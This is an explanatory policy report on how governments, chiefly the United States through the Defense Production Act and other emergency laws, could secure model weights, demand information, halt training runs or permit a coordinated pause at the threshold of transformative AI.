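# Government emergency powers and crisis decisions at the threshold of transformative AI

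## What governments would have to decide in a window of months

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives quickly, governments may have to respond with emergency powers, which let them act faster or go further than the law usually allows once specified conditions are met. Legislators wrote most of these powers for wars, epidemics and economic collapse. It is unclear how far the powers would apply in an AI crisis, or whether governments would use them in time.

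The threshold is the point at which people in a position to know judge that AI is about to become transformative, most plausibly because it can automate most AI research. The window is the months around the threshold when a government could still change what happens.

The argument for expecting so short a window is that AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times, which together would multiply the number of AIs doing research by 25 every year. This growth barely affects total research effort while the number of AIs is small. Once AI effort matches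 human effort, it dominates the total, and the paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

Human deliberation would not speed up to match. The paper describes a twentieth century that runs ten times faster, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle his answer to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision forced within a day would have been much riskier. Some preparations, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before the acceleration starts, which is one reason the paper gives for beginning now.

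*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the prospects for delay by how much political will exists to deal with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months over competitors for safety work, then hands that work to AI systems, perhaps in a rough-and-ready way. In Plan D, a small team inside a mostly indifferent company works with a limited share of the company's computing power.

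The buffer of months is therefore a company's lead over its competitors. Plan C puts that lead at two to nine months, so a government that took six months to decide would use up two thirds of the longest lead and overrun the shortest by four months. These figures are Greenblatt's planning assumptions, and no company can be sure of its lead until a competitor catches up.

### Six decisions

The decisions below have a logical order, though a real crisis would probably throw several of them at a cabinet in the same week.

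A government would first have to establish that the threshold is near. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold nearly all the evidence. The closest outside look at one of them so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It offers three figures for publication: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and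 how the company divides its computing power.

These disclosures are voluntary, so an official who needed the redacted pages would have to persuade the company to share them or get a legislature to compel it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) That subpoena would yield only one company's figures, and a government would need comparable ones from the others.

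Securing model weights comes next, because nobody can reverse a theft. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. Developers know who has access to the files and how well they are protected, while intelligence agencies know more about who is trying to steal them. Securing the weights therefore requires the company to change its systems, which takes time, and the state to share secrets with it. Delay weakens later decisions, since a halt at home achieves little if a copy is running abroad.

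Officials deciding whether to slow or halt training would have to specify what must stop. A ban on training new models would still let developers use existing ones for research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model captures the information in text, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve. Kaplan also notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss much of what makes a model useful for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s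 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a speed limit on self-improvement written into law. Developers hold the loss curves and training schedules, but making a limit binding would take a legislature, or an executive willing to stretch an existing power.

A government could also direct computing power by capping a developer's supply, cutting it off, or reassigning chips to safety research and defence. Data-centre owners know what hardware they run and chip makers know what they have sold, but only the developer knows how it divides its computing power between training, experiments and customers. In the United States, the president might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put defence-related orders first.

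How tightly a government would have to restrict computing power depends on how much a shortage of it would slow AI research, which is unsettled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching acceleration in computing power. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the view that scarce computing power holds research back, though the shortage could still slow research later. If Davidson is right, freezing the stock of chips might not stop an acceleration, and a government would have to take chips away.

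Taking control of developers is the most drastic step. It could range from placing officials on site with a veto over training runs to nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or operating control. Much of the knowledge needed to run the company is held by its staff, who can resign. A head of government would have to give the order, probably while the company was already preparing to challenge it in court.

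Dealing with other states comes last only because a government's earlier decisions determine what it can offer them. Intelligence services hold whatever is known about foreign programmes, and heads of government, diplomats and export-control officials would have to act on it. One objection to a slowdown in one country is that its rivals will catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, and he supports three bills on chip controls. That answer holds only as long as nobody steals the model weights. A government with no frontier developer on its territory has to begin with diplomacy, because it cannot make most of the first five decisions itself.

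### What a delay costs

METR's time horizon is the best available measure of the time pressure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

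According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task a model can manage, not how long it can work alone, which is a common misreading. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Their success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks around that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

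*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has picked up since. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 110 days.

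If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon grows during a delay by a factor of 2^(delay/doubling time). At the November pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, a six-month delay gives 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. The table also includes two slower estimates that METR (2026) published in January with an enlarged set of tasks, and a hypothetical case in which the present pace doubles again.

| Doubling time | Growth over 90 days | Growth over six months | Growth over a year |
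|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, whole record) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1.8 months (hypothetical) | 3.1 times | 10 times | about 100 times |

On the November trend, a horizon of 20 hours would grow to about 35 hours after 90 days and 63 hours after six months. If a commission spent six months studying one generation of models, its findings would be out of date by the time it reported.

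This arithmetic is for the case where governments delay their decision while developers keep training. If governments instead ordered a six-month halt to training and every developer obeyed, the horizon would grow little or not at all.

The calculation also assumes that the trend continues and carries over to work outside the test. The estimate of the trend holds up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Equal multiples of task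 length are also not always equally hard for AI to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours. The relation is more regular beyond half an hour, which is somewhat reassuring at present lengths.

It is more doubtful that the trend carries over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI on their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times higher than Google's. A lower starting level would not change the factor by which the horizon grows, but slower growth would, and Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations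 implied. The comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which has published less.

In a January note on the method's limits, one of the measure's creators calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", because the test tasks are self-contained and most months-long human projects involve working with other people (METR, 2026). The 3.2 is best read as a figure for software work with checkable answers. It may overstate what six months would add to a research programme, which is messier to run.

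### Whether anyone would recognize the threshold

An emergency power needs a trigger, which is an event or official finding that brings it into force. Officials can only make such a finding about something they can recognize.

There is reason to hope that an acceleration in AI progress can be detected, at least by those with access to data on unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in April 2026 that three of four capability measures had clearly accelerated, starting around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR found that capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that data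 on unreleased models ruled this out.

People with access may still disagree. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the policy's line for "dramatic acceleration". METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain about how to weigh it. If Cotra is right, one version of the threshold passed without public recognition.

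Measurements also become less precise for the most capable models, where a government would most need them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts forecasting in January that time horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few hard tasks for a precise estimate. METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the figures for how long they take humans are estimates.

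Judgment is harder still to measure, and automating research depends on it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results good enough to use. The best model was rated "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic complaint that no scale of AI ability has equal units like those on a thermometer, so nobody can say whether a given model was a large or small advance.

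Even if a government correctly judged that AI would soon do all AI research, it would still have to judge whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. Davidson treats these as separate claims. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first but only moderately more confident in the second, which depends on whether better models produce enough extra research to yield still better models when computing power stays fixed. Even without sustained acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

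On this evidence, a government is more likely to get a disputed expert judgment, based partly on confidential data, than a warning that everyone recognizes. That judgment would concern a threshold that developers may already have crossed.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No state has yet faced these decisions, so any forecast of what governments would do has to rely on existing law and past emergencies. Statutes and court rulings show what officials may do and where judges have stopped them, but they are weak evidence of whether a president or prime minister would dare to use a given power. Past emergencies show governments acting under real pressure and bearing real losses, but officials usually understood what they were seizing or rationing. That would be harder with an AI developer, which may have a new model a week after the state takes it over, when a factory would still be making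 the same product.

Crisis exercises have participants work through the actual problem, but the organizers choose the facts and the players face no electoral consequences. The conduct of governments since 2025 involves real ministers and frontier developers, though the stakes are still lower than those at the threshold of transformative AI.

A prediction that officials would use a power has some support if the power exists in law, a government has used something like it before, and players choose it in exercises. The prediction is much weaker if the power appears only in a statute or a policy paper.

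## What the US Defense Production Act allows

American officials would probably use the Defense Production Act before any other emergency law, because it already lets the president give orders to private companies. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to speed up arms production. Its drafters had steel, aluminium and machine tools in mind, so anyone applying it to an AI developer has to argue by analogy.

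Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, an Army history of the Act, describes how the original law let President Truman requisition equipment and supplies and control wages and prices. Congress let the power to requisition property expire at the first renewal in 1953, along with the powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Titles I, III and VII remain. They let the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders or pay for more production.

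### Renewed a few months at a time

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). One lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned all of the fighting in the Gulf War.

The other lapse began when the Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November with an expiry date of 30 January 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records. The annual defence bill, passed in December, moved the date to 30 September 2026. A stopgap budget law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, then moved it to 11 December. The president signed that law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As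 of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force and is due to expire in six days.

Longer renewals have been proposed. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which would extend the law to September 2031 and rewrite much of it. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), drafted for the defence bill, would change only the law's expiry date.

Parts of the act stay in effect during a lapse. During the 2025 gap, agencies could not sign new priority contracts, but they could arguably place new priority orders under contracts that already carried a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A department preparing for another lapse could therefore sign a rated standing contract for computing power now and place orders under it during the lapse. Sections 707 (the liability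 shield) and 708 (the antitrust protection) never expire.

### The working parts

| Power | What the president can do | Finding or approval needed | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (section 101) | Put a contract ahead of all others and make a capable company accept it | The contract is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
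| Allocation (section 101) | Direct materials, services and facilities to chosen uses | The same, plus two findings if the order controls a whole civilian market | The same |
| Purchases and loans (Title III) | Pay companies to expand production | A determination that the need is essential and industry will not meet it unaided | Nothing |
| Information (section 705) | Demand reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony | The information is needed to administer the Act | The same as for priority orders |
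| Voluntary agreements (section 708) | Let competitors coordinate with a defence against antitrust suits | A possible direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general's consent | Nothing |

Title I depends on the phrase "national defense", which Congress has defined broadly to cover military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". The definition does not mention AI, so a president would have to tie an order to something on the list. Infrastructure is the easiest link, because testing whether a model can break into a power grid's control systems arguably protects the grid.

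The two extra findings the president must make are that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without disrupting civilian supply badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Section 101(b) requires these findings only for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as conditions on Title I as a whole. A cap on every developer's chips would probably require them, but an order to one cloud company would not.

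Presidents delegate most of this work. Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, divides Title I authority among departments by type of resource, with the Commerce Department responsible for chips. A president can change this division without Congress. In September 2026, Trump gave the Interior and Energy departments separate authority over energy (local news report, *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026). Coordination is weaker than Congress once intended. In 2009 Congress told the president to appoint an executive director for the committee that oversees the Act's use, but no president did, and Congress later dropped the requirement.

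A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company that spends billions on data centres. Its executives would worry more about the prison term, which applies to wilful violations. Section 706 also lets the government ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that defied the order would be in contempt.

Title III allows the government to buy or subsidize production. Before it does so under section 303, the president must personally make the required determination, and Congress must approve spending above $50 million on any one shortfall. Both requirements can be waived in a national emergency, or when the president decides that a shortfall would severely impair national defence. Presidents use this waiver fairly often, and Trump did so for several energy programmes in April 2026. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart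 American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries.

In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, which put the department on course to become the largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303, although that section does not explicitly authorize buying shares. If section 303 does allow such purchases, the government could also buy shares in an AI developer that agreed to sell them. H.R. 7688 would forbid any purchase that left the government with 15% or more of a company's equity.

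### A rated order for computing power

Suppose a new model seems able to attack power grids, and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, needs 10,000 AI chips for 30 days to find out. A cloud provider has the chips but has rented most of them to other customers. The Commerce Department's regulation on priorities and allocations would take the testers through these steps:

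1. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines in writing that testing models for threats to infrastructure promotes the national defence.
2. The Commerce Department authorizes the testers to put a priority rating on their order. A DO rating outranks every unrated order, and a DX rating, kept for the most urgent programmes, outranks DO.
3. The testers send the provider an order with the rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement certifying that the order is for national defence.
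4. The provider has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. In an emergency the deadline can shrink to hours. The provider may reject the order if, for example, it does not offer the service or the buyer refuses its normal terms of sale. It may not refuse because unrated customers have booked the chips.
5. The provider makes room. If 4,000 suitable chips are idle, it has to displace customers from only 6,000. If it needs extra networking equipment, it passes the rating on to its supplier, which must also put the order first.
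6. The government pays the usual price, because section 707 forbids the provider to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable one.

Displaced customers might sue the provider, but Section 707 protects it from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying, even if a court later declares the order invalid. Courts have read this protection broadly. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that informal pressure to put Vietnam War orders first could excuse an aircraft maker's late deliveries to an airline. But in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Section 707 gives a company a defence in court and does not oblige the government to reimburse a company that ends up paying anyway.

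This would be close to an ordinary use of the Act, since the government would be buying what the provider already sells. The main worry is speed, because fifteen working days is three weeks, a large part of the two-month lead that is the shortest Greenblatt assumes a leading developer would have over its rivals. The order would also deliver only chips, so the government would still need information from the developer of an unreleased model, and some form of access to the model, to test it.

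### Executive Order 14110 and the power to demand information

Section 705 may already let officials demand evidence such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. It is also the part of the Act that a president has used most directly on AI developers.

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, very large models. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process and the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A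 cluster of that size, running constantly at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

Companies had to tell the government what they were doing, but they did not need permission to train models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter.

Critics, including the technology trade group NetChoice and Republican members of Congress, objected that Biden was using a production law to regulate an industry. Their best legal argument was that section 705 exists to help the president administer the rest of the Act, and Biden had neither placed priority orders for AI models nor allocated any chips. The Commerce Department relied on a sentence in section 705 that also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A survey of AI developers fits that sentence well enough, because the armed forces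 increasingly depend on AI, but permanent reporting of safety-test results is harder to call a study.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never finalized its rule. Federal reporting became voluntary again. California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

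The revocation did not change section 705, so a president could restore the requirement by signing a new order. The old threshold would need revising because it is set as a number of operations, and as algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer of them.

Section 705 entitles the president to obtain information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, but the Act's expiry clause does not list that section among the permanent ones. A developer that received a demand for information during a lapse in the Act would therefore have grounds to contest it.

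### Making a developer hand over or change a model

If a developer already sells access to a model, a rated order for that access on the same terms looks much like the order for chips. The legal question is harder when officials want the model weights or want the developer to change the model.

The government would start from the Act's definitions. "Materials" includes products and related technical information, and "services" includes work needed for national defence programmes. Section 101 lets the president impose an order on any person he finds "capable" of performing it, and a developer can copy its own files or retrain its own model. The government would add that defence contractors routinely build to government specifications.

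A developer would answer that the power to make a company accept an order exists only "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which means deciding which buyer is served first. If a company sells its weights to nobody, there are no other buyers for the government to be put ahead of. The Commerce Department's regulation supports this argument, since it lets a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years.

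The department could change that regulation quickly, because section 709 allows temporary rules without public comment in urgent circumstances. A court would then have to decide whether the statute supports the new rule. The Act's history would count against the government, because forcing an owner to give up something it refuses to sell, even at a fair price, comes close to the requisition power that Congress let expire in 1953.

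An order to alter a model, for example by removing or adding safeguards, raises a further dispute. The regulation lets a seller reject an order from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer would argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would reply that the phrase covers matters such as price and payment, and does not let a supplier choose which defence tasks to support. The Pentagon's reported threat in early 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic could have depended on this point.

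Staffing is another obstacle. Section 101 excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot order engineers to stay and do the retraining. This limits an order to retrain a frontier model, which requires a skilled team working in good faith, more than an order to copy files, which one cooperative employee can carry out.

An order for commercial access would probably survive a court challenge. It is doubtful that an order for the weights would survive, and more doubtful that an order to alter the model would, even without constitutional objections about property and compelled speech.

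### Halting a training run

Officials would use the Act's allocation power to halt training. Under the Commerce Department's regulation, they can issue an allocation directive, which can require a company to stop making a product, stop using particular facilities or divert them to another purpose. Read literally, the regulation covers a data centre in the middle of a training run.

The Act has also been used to ban an activity outright. In October 1950 the National Production Authority, which ran many of the Act's controls during the Korean War, banned new construction of places of amusement to save building materials.

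The ban, however, kept steel out of dance halls so that it could go into weapons. Officials who stopped a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous would free chips that no defence programme had requested. A developer would argue that allocation means moving scarce resources to where the country needs them, and does not include leaving them idle.

The government's answer is that the president may allocate facilities in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he deems necessary for national defence, which includes protecting infrastructure. On this argument, preventing the completion of a model that could disable power grids serves national defence. The Act's wording is broad enough to support this, but the developer's argument looks stronger. The Commerce Department's regulation reserves allocation for shortages that priority orders cannot solve, and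 a halt for safety reasons would not address a shortage.

Government lawyers would therefore do better to write the halt as a reallocation. The Commerce Department could assign the cluster to safety testing for 90 days, and the training run would stop as a by-product. The order would hold up only if the testers really needed the chips. If the machines sat idle, the developer would have good evidence that the testing was a pretext.

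The developer could also move the run to another cluster. Officials could respond by covering more of the developer's supply, or every developer's. But the closer they came to controlling the general market for AI chips, the more likely they would need the two findings on scarcity.

Congress may narrow the power. H.R. 7688 would confine Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Because a president can declare a national emergency alone, the bill would mostly add a public step. A draft amendment to the defence bill, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would limit control of a civilian market to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. Neither proposal would prevent a halt of a few months.

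The allocation power is most useful as a stopgap. A president could sign a directive in a day, and the developer would have to obey it or risk prosecution while asking a court to suspend it. That might give Congress a few weeks to pass a proper law, but the power would be a weak basis for a halt meant to last a year.

### Letting rivals agree to pause

Developers could avoid a dispute over government compulsion by agreeing among themselves to slow down, with common limits like those OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed. Competitors who jointly restrict what they produce risk civil suits and criminal charges under antitrust law, but Section 708 of the Act offers a defence against both.

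The government is involved throughout the procedure. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, must find that conditions exist which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". An official with delegated authority must consult the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to go ahead. The government announces each drafting meeting at least seven days in advance, chairs it and keeps a transcript. The sponsoring official then certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general must find in writing that no approach less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. An approved agreement lasts up to five years.

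If the two waiting periods ran one after the other, the first drafting meeting could take place after 17 days. The process would probably be slower in practice, since the agreement on medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic took about three months from its first public meeting to its approval in August 2020.

The protection covers both the talks and the finished agreement, and it applies to state and federal antitrust laws. During an emergency, a developer also has a defence against a suit for breach of contract if it broke the contract mainly because it was carrying out the agreement. This would matter to a developer that had promised customers a new model by a certain date.

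Whether a pause qualifies is less clear. Section 708 covers agreements "to help provide for the national defense", and Congress was thinking of companies that pool tankers or divide up production. Antitrust law exists to prevent restraints such as an agreement to produce less. Supporters could reply that section 708 would be pointless if it protected only agreements that were already lawful, and that national defence includes protecting infrastructure from the models covered by the pause.

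The attorney general's finding is probably the harder requirement to meet. If each developer could adopt the same safety standard independently, or if the government could impose one, a joint pause would not be the least anticompetitive option. Officials would have to show that no developer will slow down unless it knows its rivals are slowing down too. That case is easier to make for a narrow agreement than for a general promise to stop. A narrow agreement might, for example, bar any member from starting a training run above a stated size until outside testers have examined its previous model.

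Section 708 also gives no protection under European or British competition law, which could matter for companies that sell worldwide. Developers can refuse to join an agreement or leave it later, and if one large developer stayed out, the others might give up. The government could threaten a holdout with an allocation order, but the agreement would then look less voluntary, and the order would face all the objections to halting a training run. If developers are willing, section 708 is still the Act's most promising legal route to a slowdown, and it would remain available if the rest of the Act expired on 11 December.

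## Other US emergency powers and the limits courts set

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, or its allocation power proved too weak to halt training, a president would need another source of authority. The best-known alternatives require a declaration of national emergency. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Senator Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, has made one about AI. His declaration has no legal effect because only the president can invoke these powers.

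### Declaring a national emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must formally declare an emergency and specify which statutes he will use, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains. The declaration activates powers that Congress has already written into other laws, but does not itself give him any power over companies. In 2019 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted 123 powers that become available when the president declares an emergency, plus 13 that become available only if Congress declares one.

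The Act does not define "national emergency", so a president could apply the term to AI with little legal difficulty. Finding a statute on the list that fits would be harder. By mid-2024 presidents had declared 71 emergencies under the Act, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) was the only or main statute used in 65 of them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*.

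An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including one President Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's approval. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed the resolution. Override votes of 248–181 in the House and 53–36 in the Senate fell short of the required two-thirds, according to the Cato Institute. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, with a resolution that President Biden signed.

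Annual renewal does not check an order that lasts only a few months, and Congress could stop such an order only with a two-thirds majority in both houses within weeks. Some reform bills would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Until one of them passes, the courts are a developer's main protection.

Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, worries that fear of catastrophic AI risk will make officials used to invoking these powers before any emergency has happened. The risk is real, given how long emergencies last once declared. But waiting is also risky. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have usually regulated new technologies after a disaster, and argue that this may be too late with misaligned AI. A halt to training is useful only before the dangerous model exists, so a president who ordered one would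 have to rely on a prediction that the model would be dangerous.

### A 90-day halt as a test case

Suppose the president declares an emergency and orders every developer in the United States to stop all training runs above a set size for 90 days. The companies are American, and their chips are in American data centers. Five laws might seem to support the order.

| Law | Does it need a declared emergency? | Limiting words | Does it reach a domestic company's own computers? |
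|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA (1977) | Yes | Property in which a foreign country or national "has any interest" | Only through a foreign interest |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Yes | A device "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles" | Probably not |
| Export control law | No | "Export", "reexport" or transfer within a foreign country | Not if the chips and the technology stay with American staff at home |
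| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | No | An invention disclosed in an "application for patent" | No. It restricts disclosure, not use |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | No | Data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" | Only if the model would produce such data |

IEEPA has the most promising wording, since it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. The threat must come largely from abroad, and a president could cite foreign attempts to steal model weights. The statute also requires a foreign interest in the property, which is harder to show. Government lawyers might point to a developer's foreign shareholders or customers. Courts have read this requirement generously, and after 2001 they let the Treasury freeze the funds of American charities in which foreign groups had a beneficial interest. But those groups were the target of the sanctions. If a small foreign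 stake were enough to put a company's computers under presidential control, IEEPA would cover most large American businesses, so a judge would have good reason to reject the argument.

IEEPA is more useful for regulating business with foreign customers. Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on it for a proposed rule that would require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could also require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling their services abroad. Even this use of IEEPA is uncertain, because the law exempts "information" and "informational materials", and no court has decided whether model weights fall under that exemption.

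Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close or take over certain electronic devices in a national emergency. Computers meet the first requirement, that a device can emit radiation within a wide band of radio frequencies, but not the requirement that it be suitable as a navigational aid. Congress added the navigation requirement in 1951, when planners feared that enemy bombers would home in on American radio signals. A separate subsection allows the president to close facilities for wire communication, but only during war or the threat of war. Cutting a data centre's outside connections would leave its chips running, so a training run inside a single building could continue, though one spread over several sites might have to stop.

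The Center for American Progress, a think tank, was among the groups that proposed using emergency powers on AI. Axios' *How agencies can regulate AI without new powers* (2024) lists both IEEPA and the Communications Act among the groups' recommendations. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, think courts would probably reject either law as a basis for making American developers submit models for government review. A halt would burden developers more than a review, so it should be harder to defend in court.

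The two secrecy laws add little to the government's emergency powers over AI. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the Patent Office can keep a patent application secret for a year at a time if a defence agency considers disclosure dangerous. But AI developers mostly protect their training methods as trade secrets rather than patenting them, and a company under a secrecy order could still use its invention. The Atomic Energy Act lets the attorney general ask a court to forbid acts that would disclose nuclear weapons data. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the Department of Energy might stretch this into a permit system by ruling that models that fail certain safety tests are likely to be able to produce such data. This would work better for blocking the release of a particular model than for blocking training, and it would not help with models that are dangerous because they can hack or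 automate AI research.

### How far export controls reach

Export law applies when goods, software or technical knowledge cross a border or pass to a foreign national. A rule issued in November 2026 shows that the law is very strong within those limits.

Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there.

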